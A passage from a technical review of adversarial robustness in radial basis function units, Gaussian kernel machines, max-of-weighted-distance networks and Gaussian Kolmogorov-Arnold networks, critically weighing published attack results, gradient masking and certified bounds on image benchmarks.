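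The most striking result is for Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, which kept 73.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 40/255 (about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1). The adversarially trained LeNet and fully connected network kept 28.0% and 20.1%. For the other Gaussian machines, the main text gives 12.5% for ridge regression and 16.2% for the SVM, but the appendix gives 3.9% for the SVM. The ridge regression figure matches the appendix's figure for the *Laplacian* logistic model at this budget. That may be a coincidence, but the SVM figures also conflict, so both Gaussian baselines are less certain than their precision suggests.

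The Gaussian logistic model is more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images. On FashionMNIST it classified 87.0% of them correctly, against 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet. On QMNIST the accuracies were 97.5%, 98.9% and 99.5%, respectively.

Yadav and colleagues also searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that fooled each model on each image. For the median KMNIST image, fooling the logistic machine took a change nearly twice as large as fooling the adversarially trained networks. It also took a larger change for the median image in FashionMNIST and QMNIST.

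The kernel machines were much less impressive on colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 experiments covered only five pairs of classes, such as dogs against ships. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of them, by at most 4 percentage points. LeNet matched the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and was more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. These results agree with the smallest-perturbation results of Fawzi and colleagues, in which RBF units helped a good deal on digits but little on photographs.

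### Width, smoothness and learned features

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels both belong to the Matérn family, which has a smoothness parameter ν. The Laplacian has ν = 1/2, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν goes to infinity. Yadav and colleagues varied ν under squared loss while holding the width and the penalty fixed. Robust accuracy fell as the kernel got smoother on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but showed no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. With logistic loss, by contrast, the Gaussian kernel generally did better than the Laplacian.

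Narrower Laplacian kernels were usually more robust to large perturbations but less accurate on clean images. For Gaussian kernels, the effect of width varied with the dataset. Except on SVHN, a larger penalty λ also made some models more robust to large perturbations but less accurate on clean images.

A kernel on raw pixels weights every pixel equally, which is a poor fit for photographs. Recursive feature machines try to correct this by measuring distance with a matrix M, as the Mahalanobis distance does with Σ⁻¹. After each round of training, the method sets M to the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training images, so directions in which the classifier's output f changes quickly count for more in the next round.

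Feature learning improves accuracy but tends to undo the robustness. On SVHN, it raised one Gaussian machine's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5%. Under perturbations of 2/255, the machine with learned features was still slightly ahead of the plain kernel, at 56.6% against 53.9%. At 8/255 it fell behind, with 21.3% against 34.4%, and at 40/255 it had 2.3% against 15.8%. On KMNIST and QMNIST, ridge regression with the plain kernel was also more robust than the recursive version. If the robustness comes from measuring distances on raw pixels, it is hardest to keep on images where raw pixels are least useful.

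### Earlier attacks on Gaussian support vector machines

Researchers were attacking kernel machines before they paid much attention to attacks on deep networks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) presented a gradient-based attack on several widely used classifiers, including SVMs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) showed that an attacker without access to the target classifier can train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute by gradient descent, and reliably fool the target with the result.

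Han and Rubinstein's *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) is the most useful of these studies for judging the 2026 result. In its Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), a larger γ means a narrower unit. The standard attack followed the gradient that lowers the score of the current class, for at most 30 steps. When turning 3s into 4s, it succeeded on every image at γ = 0.01, on 53.4% at γ = 0.05 and on 5.3% at γ = 0.5, while the SVM's clean accuracy stayed above 99%. These results alone are not enough to conclude that narrow local units make a classifier robust without reducing its clean accuracy.

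Han and Rubinstein noticed that with narrow kernels the scores are close to zero and nearly flat in the gaps between classes, so an attack that only moves away from the current class can end up in a gap without getting nearer to any other class. They changed the attack to move in the direction that lowers the ratio f₁/f₂, where f₁ is the score of the current class and f₂ is the score of the runner-up.

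The case of one unit per class shows why this helps. Lowering f₁/f₂ is the same as lowering log f₁ − log f₂, and the logarithm of a Gaussian unit is −γ times a squared distance, which does not flatten out far from the centre. If the two centres are x₁ and x₂, the attack direction works out as a positive multiple of

2γ(x₂ − x₁)

This points from the correct centre to the wrong one, wherever the image is. The unit's own gradient, by contrast, nearly vanishes far from its centre.

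Against RBF SVMs classifying all ten MNIST digits with γ = 0.5, the ordinary attack succeeded about 24% of the time. The ratio attack succeeded every time, both at this setting and at other values of γ between 0.01 and 10. It changed each image by a total of about 17.8 (the sum of the absolute changes over all 784 pixels). Linear SVMs required a total change of about 20 under the same attack, so the local units gave no extra protection. These attacks did not limit the change to any one pixel, so their success rates cannot be converted into robust accuracy at a given ε. The ratio attack can fail when the runner-up's score is negative. On USPS, a set of digits from envelopes, it succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary attack. Against an RBF network with 600 units, it did slightly worse than plain gradient descent, which succeeded on 79.9% of images.

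Yadav and colleagues cite this work for the finding that less smooth kernels are much more robust, but they do not mention that the better attack removed the effect on MNIST. They also cite a thesis by Wang (2021), *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, which concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". They explain the disagreement by saying that kernel machines are robust when properly tuned. They may be right, but a stalled attack would also make the results disagree.

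### Whether the 73.4% would survive a better attack

Every attack on images in the 2026 study used cross-entropy. Its gradient is a weighted sum of gradients of score differences, fⱼ − f꜀, where c is the correct class. Han and Rubinstein warned specifically about this objective. Near a narrow unit's centre, the largest term in such a difference comes from the nearest training images, so following its gradient mostly moves the image away from its own class. PGD takes the sign of the gradient, so tiny gradients are not a problem unless they round to zero, but this does not correct a bad direction.

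Cross-entropy is also a riskier attack loss for the logistic machine than for the ridge machine. Ridge regression is trained towards scores of 1 and 0, which softmax turns into a top probability of e/(e + 9), about 0.23, when there are ten classes. The loss is then far from flat. Logistic training doesn't limit the top probability in this way, so PGD could stall as it does when the logits are multiplied by 1,000. AutoAttack's second component avoids this problem, but the study did not use it. The attack may therefore have been weakest against the model that scored best. The Gaussian logistic machine's modest clean accuracy is some evidence against this, because a model that fits its data loosely is less likely to be so confident.

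Yadav and colleagues tested for gradient masking with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by shifting every pixel randomly up or down, comparing the losses, and averaging over several random patterns. If the model's own gradients were misleading, SPSA could do better than PGD, which relies on them. SPSA did worse on all the kernel machines proper, which they took to mean that there was no masking.

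Masking was severe in another of their models, a random-feature classifier. This type of classifier approximates a kernel machine by passing the input through many random linear units, which reduces the computation needed for large datasets. With the Laplacian kernel and 50,000 random features, it appeared to keep 71.2% accuracy on KMNIST under PGD at 40/255, but SPSA cut that to 8.1%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Yadav and colleagues say the white-box figures for these models "should not be taken at face value".

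The apparent 71.2% is uncomfortably close to 73.4%. The two models are different, and the Gaussian versions of the random-feature classifier showed no masking. But the SPSA check for Gaussian logistic regression covered FashionMNIST and QMNIST, not KMNIST, where the headline number comes from. SPSA was also a weak check, because it estimated a gradient with 784 entries by averaging over 16 random patterns (32 for logistic regression). Against the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, accuracy was 58.9% under SPSA and 3.9% under PGD. An attack that can fall 55 points short of PGD would detect only very severe masking, so its failure to beat PGD is weak evidence that the logistic machine has no masking.

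A simpler problem with the comparison with adversarial training is that it tests networks far outside their training budgets. The KMNIST networks were trained on perturbations of up to 16/255, so a test at 40/255 is 2.5 times that limit. The FashionMNIST networks were trained at 8/255 and the QMNIST networks at 24/255. A model would be expected to do badly so far outside its training budget, so the test is not a fair measure of adversarial training. The image-by-image comparison is fairer because it does not depend on one chosen budget, but it relies on the same cross-entropy attack.

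Yadav and colleagues also trained a kernel machine adversarially, by adding a penalty on the gradient of the scores at each training image. The penalty is proportional to ε, much like the ε‖w‖₁ that measures the weakness of a linear unit. On KMNIST, this Gaussian logistic machine scored 88.4% on clean images and 66.6% under PGD at the largest budget in their SPSA comparison. SPSA did run on KMNIST this time, and was again a weaker attack than PGD. Training took about a day, compared with half a minute for the ordinary version.

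### Why the loss should matter so much

If locality were enough to make a classifier robust, the three Gaussian machines should have done about equally well, because they have the same kind of units in the same places. The exact baselines are in some doubt, but changing the loss moved the figure from 73.4% to between 4% and 16%, so locality explains at most part of the result.

One possible reason is how tightly each machine fits its data. What matters is the gap between two classes' scores relative to how steeply that gap changes. Ridge regression with a small penalty has to produce 1 at one image and 0 at a similar image from another class. It does this with large weights of opposite signs, which makes the function steep between them. Logistic regression, if trained by gradient steps from zero, starts out much gentler. After one step, the difference between the scores of classes c and j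 is proportional to

Σ K(x, xᵢ) over class c − Σ K(x, xᵢ) over class j

so the machine simply picks the class whose training images are most similar to x in total. Later steps add weight to the images it gets wrong and sharpen the boundary. A logistic machine that has not gone far down this road would be smoother, less accurate on clean images and harder to attack, which fits the reported pattern.

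The pattern has other possible causes, though. Yadav and colleagues tuned the width separately for each loss and from different lists, with σ between 0.05 and 6 for ridge regression and SVMs and between 0.5 and 4 for logistic regression, so the 73.4% and the 12.5% may come from kernels of different widths. The logistic loss also does not produce the effect by itself, since the Laplacian kernel with logistic loss kept only 12.5% on KMNIST, about the same as the Laplacian SVM. An experiment that held the Gaussian width fixed, changed only the loss and attacked the score differences as well as the cross-entropy would separate these explanations. Until someone runs it, I would put less weight on the 73.4% than on the smaller gains that appear across several kernels and losses on FashionMNIST.

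### What is provable for Gaussian kernels

A certified radius does not depend on how good the attack was. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived one for any classifier with smooth scores. Let c be the predicted class for x. For an ℓ2 change, the decision cannot move to class j as long as the length of the change is below

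min { R, (f꜀(x) − fⱼ(x)) / max ‖∇f꜀(y) − ∇fⱼ(y)‖ }

where the maximum runs over all points y within distance R of x. The numerator is the lead that class c has, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink nearby, which is a local Lipschitz constant. Taking the smallest value over all the rival classes, and then the best choice of R, gives the certified radius. For linear classifiers the bound is exact.

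A single Gaussian unit is steepest at a distance of 1/√(2γ) from its centre, where its slope is about 0.86√γ. Suppose two classes have one unit each and the right class leads by 0.5. With γ = 0.125, the lead shrinks at a rate of at most 0.61, so no input change shorter than 0.82 can flip the decision. With γ = 0.5, that guaranteed distance drops to 0.41. For the same lead, narrower units have a weaker guarantee, even though they looked robust to plain gradient descent.

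A real kernel machine adds up thousands of units, which makes the bound loose. Hein and Andriushchenko bound the slope one pair of training images at a time, assuming the worst case for each pair, even though many of the terms cancel. They call the result "not very tight". With 60,000 training images there are 1.8 billion pairs, and the bound takes so much computation that they could compute it only for their best settings.

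Their experiments used the Gaussian kernel and cross-entropy throughout and changed only the penalty. One version penalised complicated functions in the standard way, and the other penalised differences between the gradients of the class scores at the training images. On MNIST, the second version had a lower test error, and fooling it took larger changes to the images. Robustness can therefore vary while the kernel and loss stay the same, which supports the idea that the steepness of the fitted function determines robustness.

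*Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (2020) applies a simplified form of the theorem to Gaussian-kernel classifiers on MNIST and USPS to find a safe perturbation size for each image. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) gives a lower bound for Gaussian processes, a probabilistic relative of kernel machines. This bound covers the whole input space, so it applies to any future input that the model classifies confidently. The designer can get a larger bound by accepting lower accuracy and more computing time.

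Kernel machines are not safe in general. Very wide neural networks, trained in very small steps, behave like kernel machines whose kernel depends on the network's architecture. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) reports that perturbations computed from that kernel also fool the trained networks, so a kernel machine can have the same weakness as the network it mirrors. The 73.4% for Yadav and colleagues' Gaussian logistic machine is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and they prove no lower limit.

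## Why deep networks of local units are hard to train

A kernel machine is easy to train because its local units stay fixed on the training images. This does not work in a deep network, because the second layer responds to the outputs of the first, which keep changing during training. Training therefore has to find the centres as well as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several models of this kind in 2014, including deep RBF networks. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist attack had a high error on its training set. Quadratic inhibition is a term that lowers a unit's response in proportion to a squared quantity, as −β‖x − μ‖² does in an RBF unit.

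They reported this in one sentence, with no architectures or error rates, but drew a broad conclusion from it. They argued that models built from linear parts are easy to train and easy to attack for the same reason, so designers have to trade ease of training against resistance to attack. They hoped that better training methods would eventually remove this trade-off.

### How the gradient vanishes

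Training moves a centre by following the gradient of the loss, and that gradient contains the gradient of the unit's own response. For φ = exp(−βr²), with r = ‖x − μ‖,

∇_μ φ = 2β(x − μ) exp(−βr²)

The gradient of a unit's response exp(−βr²) with respect to its centre has length 2βr·exp(−βr²), where r is the distance between the input and the centre. This length grows until r = 1/√(2β), then shrinks towards zero. If the input and the centre are images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and they differ by 1 at 100 pixels and match elsewhere, then r² = 100. With β = 1, the response is e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the gradient has a length of about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. If the gradient stayed that small, moving the centre a distance of 1 at a learning rate of 0.1 would take more than 10⁴² steps. At a slightly larger distance, the response rounds to exactly zero in the 32-bit arithmetic that most training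 uses.

An RBF unit has a useful slope only in a thin shell around its centre. If no training image falls near that shell, the unit never learns. A ReLU also has zero slope for some inputs, but when it is active its slope is the same however far away the input is.

The gradient with respect to the input has the same length as the gradient with respect to the centre and the opposite sign. Layers below a silent RBF unit therefore receive no gradient through it, and neither does an attacker who uses FGSM or PGD. This makes the 2014 trade-off harder to interpret, because vanishing gradients can both make a model look robust and stop it from learning. Any trick that restores a useful gradient for training may also give attackers a better one.

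Stacking local layers makes training harder. If the first layer's outputs are near zero for almost every image, the second layer receives almost the same input each time and cannot distinguish the images. Training on the squared distance itself, which does not fade, avoids this problem in the last layer, but a hidden unit has to pass its faded response on to the next layer.

### Why wider units are not enough

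A smaller β widens the units, but in many dimensions it also makes their responses nearly identical. Suppose each coordinate of a centre starts as a random number between 0 and 1. The squared distance from that centre to any black-and-white image of 784 pixels is about 784/3 ≈ 261, so at β = 1 the response is below 10⁻¹¹³, which is effectively zero. Setting β = 1/261 raises the typical response to 0.37. But the squared distances from one image to different random centres have a standard deviation of only about 8, so about two-thirds of the units output between 0.36 and 0.38.

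Starting the centres on the data makes training easier. The shallow networks of the 1980s did this by clustering the training examples and putting one centre on each cluster. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) extends the idea to several layers, using k-means clustering to place each layer's centres in a network that detects inputs unlike the training data. The width is then set by β = 4/d², where d is an estimate of how far the data lie from the centres. A point at distance d gets a response of e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, which is small but enough to learn from.

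Starting values matter a great deal when training deep networks. *Deep Complex-valued Radial Basis Function Neural Networks and Parameter Selection* (2024) tested networks with two, three and four hidden layers. Repeated attempts from random starting values never converged, while training with the paper's own method of choosing them converged. However, adding layers while keeping the total at 64 units left the error unchanged.

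Even with good initialization, each narrow RBF unit covers only a small part of its input space. Ten linear units can divide a high-dimensional space into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, because each one splits the whole space in two, whereas ten narrow RBF units respond only inside ten small balls and give nearly the same output everywhere else.

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the poor generalisation of RBF units on their being "not invariant to any significant transformations". Moving a digit by one pixel can take it out of a unit's range, as in the earlier example of a shifted stroke. If a digit can appear in 25 positions, at five slants and in three thicknesses, covering one way of writing it could take up to 375 units. Each unit has 784 coordinates, so the network could have to learn up to 294,000 numbers for one style of one digit. Ordinary image networks avoid much of this by convolution, which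 applies the same small unit to every patch of the image.

Most designers have responded by giving each local unit fewer inputs, which shortens the distance that goes into the exponential. One group instead changed how the unit measures distance and also replaced the gradient.

### Bell curves for single features

Zhao and Griffin reduced each local unit to a single input. They studied the features in a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST and found that clean digits gave each feature a roughly Gaussian spread, with only weak correlation between features. Images of pure noise usually fell outside the dense part of that spread, even though the network was about 99% confident in its labels for them. They reasoned that a function that suppresses unusually high and unusually low values should suppress abnormal inputs. They tried two such functions, which they call symmetric activation functions:

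- the one-dimensional RBF, σ(z) = exp(−z²)
- the mirrored ReLU, which rises in a straight line from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 0, then falls back to 0 at z = 1

Each function acts on one output z of an ordinary convolutional layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard spread, keeps z near the size where the functions have a useful slope. Zhao and Griffin found it necessary to prevent vanishing gradients. They also put one-dimensional RBFs on the ten final outputs and kept a ReLU between the last two layers.

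The loss combined the usual log-probability with a penalty for a low absolute score on the correct class, so that the network could reject nonsense by scoring every class low. Some training images had random noise added. Noisy copies of the average training image served as examples of nonsense.

These networks did train, and on CIFAR-10 the mirrored-ReLU version without the extra noise reached 80.6% clean accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary network's 78.3%. The table gives the accuracy of the version trained with both kinds of noise against a single-step gradient-sign attack.

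| Dataset and budget | Ordinary network | With mirrored ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 46.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 6.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 78.3% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | 11.5% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | 6.2% | 24.9% |

The MNIST accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 is higher than the 82.1% of the adversarially trained maxout network from 2014. Zhao and Griffin used only a single-step attack, aimed at the wrong class with the largest gradient. They argue that the functions have almost no slope away from the dense regions, so the gradient is small and an attacker needs a large perturbation. But a small gradient at one point does not show that the function stays flat a short distance away, which is a reason to test with more steps. The mirrored ReLU has a slope of exactly zero outside −1 to 1, so a gradient attack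 can easily have no gradient to follow. These results come from the designers themselves, and they are weak evidence without an attack that takes many steps or uses no gradients.

This unit is also less local than its name suggests. Since z = w·x + b is a linear function of the patch, exp(−z²) changes only along the direction of w. The patches that excite the unit form an infinite slab rather than a ball, and an attacker can still move z by ε‖w‖₁. Zhao and Griffin prove that two layers of symmetric functions can approximate a ball arbitrarily closely, but classifying with such balls would need a huge number of units, and they did not build such a network.

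### Local units on top of ordinary features

Vidnerová and Neruda (2018), in *Deep Networks with RBF Layers to Prevent Adversarial Examples*, added an RBF network to the end of a trained network. The trained network was either fully connected or a small convolutional one, each with ten softmax outputs. They drew the RBF centres at random between 0 and 1, set all the widths to one value and retrained the whole stack for three epochs (passes through the training set). They repeated this for 30 trained networks of each kind and attacked the results with FGSM.

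Training this way works because the distances are short. Two points with ten coordinates between 0 and 1 have a squared distance of at most 10, compared with several hundred for MNIST pixels. The results depend on the width roughly as the gradient formula predicts. The table gives the average accuracy of the fully connected version.

| Starting β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
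| No RBF network | 98.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 97.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 69.5% |
| 10 | 80.9% | 21.5% |

At β = 0.01, a unit still outputs 0.90 at the largest possible distance, so it is hardly local, and the network is no more robust than before. At β = 10, the response at a typical starting distance is about 10⁻¹⁵, and the worst of the 30 networks reached only 58.6% on clean digits. The poor clean accuracy at β = 0.1 does not fit this account. The convolutional version also did best at β = 2, with 98.9% accuracy on clean digits and 74.6% under FGSM, where the plain network reached 8.5%.

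It is hard to see how the added layers could make the classifier more robust. If a perturbed 3 makes the original network output nearly 1 for the class 8, the RBF network receives almost the same ten numbers as it does for a real 8, so it cannot separate the two. The reported robustness arose either because three epochs of retraining changed the lower layers substantially, or because FGSM followed a gradient that had shrunk in the softmax and again in the Gaussian units. The second seems more likely, because accuracy under attack ranged from 66% to 95% between networks that differed only in their random starting values. A many-step attack on the ten original outputs would settle the question, but the published results use only FGSM.

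Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, put local units inside the network. At each position in a convolutional layer there is a short feature vector v, with one number per channel. Their block compares it with learned centres:

φₖ = exp(−βₖ (v − cₖ)ᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (v − cₖ))

The matrix Ψ serves as the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance, but it is learned by backpropagation together with the centres, the widths and the rest of the network. Writing Ψ as AAᵀ and learning A keeps the distance from going negative. The block outputs weighted sums of the φₖ, which are appended to the ordinary features instead of replacing them.

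Training succeeds because the ordinary features are appended, so gradients can flow through them even when every RBF unit is inactive. An attacker can also use this path. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 99.4%, slightly above the 99.3% of the plain three-layer network. The table shows accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Iterated FGSM takes several small gradient-sign steps, the momentum version also carries over part of its previous direction, and SPSA is the gradient-free attack described earlier.

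| Attack | Budget ε | Plain network | With RBF blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.3 | 9.7% | 85.8% |
| Iterated FGSM, 5 steps | 0.3 | 0.7% | 78.9% |
| Momentum version, 10 steps | 0.3 | 0.5% | 64.3% |
| SPSA | 0.3 | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.1 | 13.7% | 81.6% |

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues concluded that there was no gradient masking because iterative attacks beat FGSM, larger budgets lowered accuracy more, and the network withstood SPSA. But SPSA lowered accuracy by 8 points more than the five-step gradient attack at the same budget, which should not happen if the gradients are useful and the attack has run long enough. Accuracy was also still falling steeply as the number of steps rose from 1 to 5 to 10. Forty steps with a budget of only 0.1 lowered accuracy nearly as much as five steps with a budget of 0.3. A 40-step attack at 0.3 would probably reduce accuracy to well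 below 64.3%.

They also tested the blocks on chest X-rays sorted into healthy and unhealthy. A five-step attack cut the accuracy of a large network with RBF blocks from 74% to 65%, while the same network without them fell to 0%. The test set had 200 images, and guessing would score about 50%. For outlining skin lesions, a network called U-Net scored 0.77 on clean images by the Dice measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. After a thirty-step attack it scored 0.44, while a version with RBF blocks scored 0.72. A second network, V-Net, scored 0.69 under attack with the blocks and 0.71 with adversarial training. Learning Ψ as well as the widths raised V-Net's clean score with the blocks from 0.77 to 0.82.

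### Taking the largest difference instead of the sum

A perturbation can silence an ordinary RBF unit by changing many pixels slightly, because the squared distance adds up all the changes. de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, removed the sum. The RBFI unit (the "I" stands for the infinity norm) computes

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²)

Here w is the centre and each uᵢ ≥ 0 sets how strongly input i affects the unit. When uᵢ is close to zero, that input has almost no effect, so one unit can cover a much larger region than a ball. Only the largest weighted difference affects the output, so the unit works like a logical AND and is active only if every input that matters is close to its value in w. A second type of unit, one minus this expression, works like an OR, and the best networks alternated the two types.

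De Alfaro compared the units by their sensitivity, the largest possible change in output per unit of ε for very small ε. For n inputs with equal weights of size 1, the sensitivities are

- ReLU: ‖w‖₁ = n, or 784 for an MNIST image
- ordinary RBF unit: √(2/e)·‖u‖₂ = 0.86√n, or about 24
- RBFI unit: √(2/e)·maxᵢ uᵢ, or 0.86 whatever the number of inputs

The paper prints (2/e)·maxᵢ uᵢ² for the RBFI unit, which is the square of the correct value, but neither value grows with n. This counters the εmn argument, at least for a single unit.

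RBFI units are no easier to train than other local units. They have the same flat exponential, and their maximum passes a gradient to only one input at a time. With ordinary gradients, a network with layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units reached only 86.4% on clean MNIST. De Alfaro left the network's outputs unchanged but replaced the true derivatives in backpropagation with what the paper calls pseudogradients. For the exponential e⁻ᶻ, the true derivative −e⁻ᶻ becomes −1/√(1 + z). At z = 100 this gives −0.0995 instead of about −4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For the maximum y of several values zᵢ, the derivative for each input becomes e^(zᵢ − y), so inputs close to the maximum also receive a substantial gradient.

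With pseudogradients, the same network reached 96.8%. A version with alternating AND and OR layers reached 97.0%, the same as a network of S-shaped units but below the 98.6% of a ReLU network. Deeper networks of 128-unit layers could also be trained, reaching 95.5%. Pseudogradients made this new kind of local unit trainable, but the ordinary RBF units that Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind remained harder to train even with them, especially in deep networks, which surprised de Alfaro.

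After ordinary training, the RBFI network kept 94.9% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.3 and 93.3% under ten-step iterated FGSM. Both attacks followed the true gradient, which was nearly useless for training, so a better attack seemed plausible. In *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019) renamed the units MWD (max of weighted distance) and attacked them with the pseudogradient. The table gives accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

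| Network and attack gradient | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, true gradient | 98.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 81.2% |
| MWD, true gradient | 97.0% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| MWD, pseudogradient | 97.0% | 85.9% | 78.9% | 90.7% |

The false derivatives that made the network trainable also made it easier to attack. In the designers' own re-test, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 78.9%, which shows that the first result was partly gradient masking. The PGD column is not much use because their version of PGD did not take gradient-sign steps, and it left a ReLU network with 81.2% accuracy where iterated FGSM left 0.1%. The most useful figure is 78.9%, though ten steps from a single starting point may not find the worst case.

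The most valuable part of the 2019 work is its use of interval bounds, which do not depend on any attack. They start from the range of values each pixel can take within the perturbation budget and give the range of outputs each unit can produce, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the decision.

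Suppose a unit has u = 3 for a pixel whose target is 0, and ε = 0.2. A black pixel stays between 0 and 0.2, so on its own it would give a response of at least e^(−0.36) ≈ 0.70. A white pixel stays between 0.8 and 1, so the response is at most e^(−5.76) ≈ 0.003. Each input sets a lower and an upper limit in this way, and the unit's range runs from the smallest lower limit to the smallest upper limit. The paper prints "max" for both of these minima over the inputs, almost certainly a misprint, since a single ignored pixel would then push both limits to about 1. Computing the ranges takes two or three times as much work as computing the output.

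At ε = 0.2, Agrawal and colleagues guarantee more than 80% accuracy on the MNIST test images (83% according to the abstract) after ordinary training. For budgets between 0.05 and 0.25, the guaranteed accuracy is higher than that of adversarially trained ReLU networks under iterated FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours the MWD network, because the adversarial training lasted ten epochs and its strongest version used the same weak PGD. The guarantee doesn't depend on this comparison, and it is the best evidence that hidden local units can make a network robust.

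It may not extend far beyond MNIST, though. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, and de Alfaro chose the upper limit of 3 for u with this in mind. At that limit, if a pixel starts on its target, a change of 0.3 lowers the unit's response from 1 to about 0.44, while a full change from background to ink lowers it to about 0.0001. Much simpler methods also help on such images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues quote a baseline in which an ordinary convolutional network first rounds each pixel to black or white, and it kept 70% accuracy under iterated FGSM at 0.3. Colour photographs have no such gap between pixel values, so a unit that tolerates large changes there would also miss much of what distinguishes the classes. Both RBFI papers report results only for MNIST and leave convolutional versions to future work.

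### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks with Gaussian functions

Local functions have returned to deep learning in the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), mostly for reasons unrelated to robustness. In an ordinary network each connection multiplies its input by one weight. In a KAN each connection applies its own learned function of one variable, and each unit adds up the results. The first KANs built these functions from B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. Li (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks are Radial Basis Function Networks*, showed that Gaussian bumps are a good approximation and much faster to compute. In this version, FastKAN, the function on each connection is

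φ(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−(t − cᵢ)²/(2h²))

with centres cᵢ spread along a line and a fixed width h.

This is an RBF network with a one-dimensional input on every connection, and it trains because some centre is close to t as long as t stays in the range the centres cover. According to *TabKAN* (2025), FastKAN applies layer normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's values, to keep inputs from drifting out of this range. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the flat tails that remain at the edges and a variant that adds an ordinary activation function to keep a slope there. The width still has to be chosen carefully. *Making Gaussian Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Reliable and Accurate* (2026) notes, from classical RBF work, that a poor width leads either to weak approximation or to equations so sensitive that small rounding errors spoil the solution.

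None of this gives a Gaussian KAN the property that made RBF units look robust in 2014. Each unit computes φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ), so a small change of ε to every input can move the output by roughly

ε(|φ₁′(x₁)| + … + |φₙ′(xₙ)|)

This is ε‖w‖₁ again, with the slopes of the functions in place of the weights. Each function is local in a single input, not in the whole image, so many small changes add up as they do in a linear unit.

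Experiments support this. In *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) attacked FastKAN and RBF-KAN, which mixes Gaussians with B-splines. They used ten gradient steps with momentum and a perturbation limit of 32/255, about half the size of the 2014 perturbations. With full access to the model, the attack succeeded on 100% of both MNIST and FashionMNIST images for FastKAN, and on 99.9% of MNIST and 99.6% of FashionMNIST images for RBF-KAN.

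In the same study, a transfer attack alone would have made FastKAN look robust, because examples built on RBF-KAN fooled it only 12.4% of the time on MNIST. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to steep, uneven loss surfaces, which make the attack overfit the model it was built on. Their improved transfer attack raised the rate to 25.4%, still far below the 100% of a direct attack. Examples built on FastKAN fooled a fully connected network 4.9% of the time with the ordinary attack and 86.1% of the time with the improved one.

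Studies of the wider KAN family are less discouraging, but they mostly concern B-splines. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Alter, 2024) found that small and medium KANs were not consistently more robust than standard networks of similar size, while large ones were markedly more robust. The number and smoothness of the spline pieces also affected robustness.

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, tested three KAN-based image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Without any defence, they had 19% to 36% accuracy after a single FGSM step with ε = 0.03, but only 2% to 8% after fifty steps of PGD with nearly the same ε, 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to between 38% and 55% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points in each case. The published robustness figures for symmetric activation functions and for Vidnerová and Neruda's added RBF network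 all come from single-step attacks, so the gap between one step and fifty is a reason to be cautious about both methods.

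## What a distance-based output layer changes and what it leaves alone

If only the last layer uses distances, the feature extractor remains an ordinary stack of linear units, so the vanishing gradients of hidden RBF units are much less of a problem. Each class k has a centre μₖ in feature space, and the classifier picks the class with the smallest ‖f(x) − μₖ‖², as LeNet-5 did.

With one centre per class and the same width for every class, an RBF output layer divides feature space the same way a linear layer does, even though each unit's response fades with distance.

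### The nearest centre and softmax regression

Take minus the squared distance as the logit of class k and multiply it out:

−‖f(x) − μₖ‖² = −‖f(x)‖² + 2μₖ·f(x) − ‖μₖ‖²

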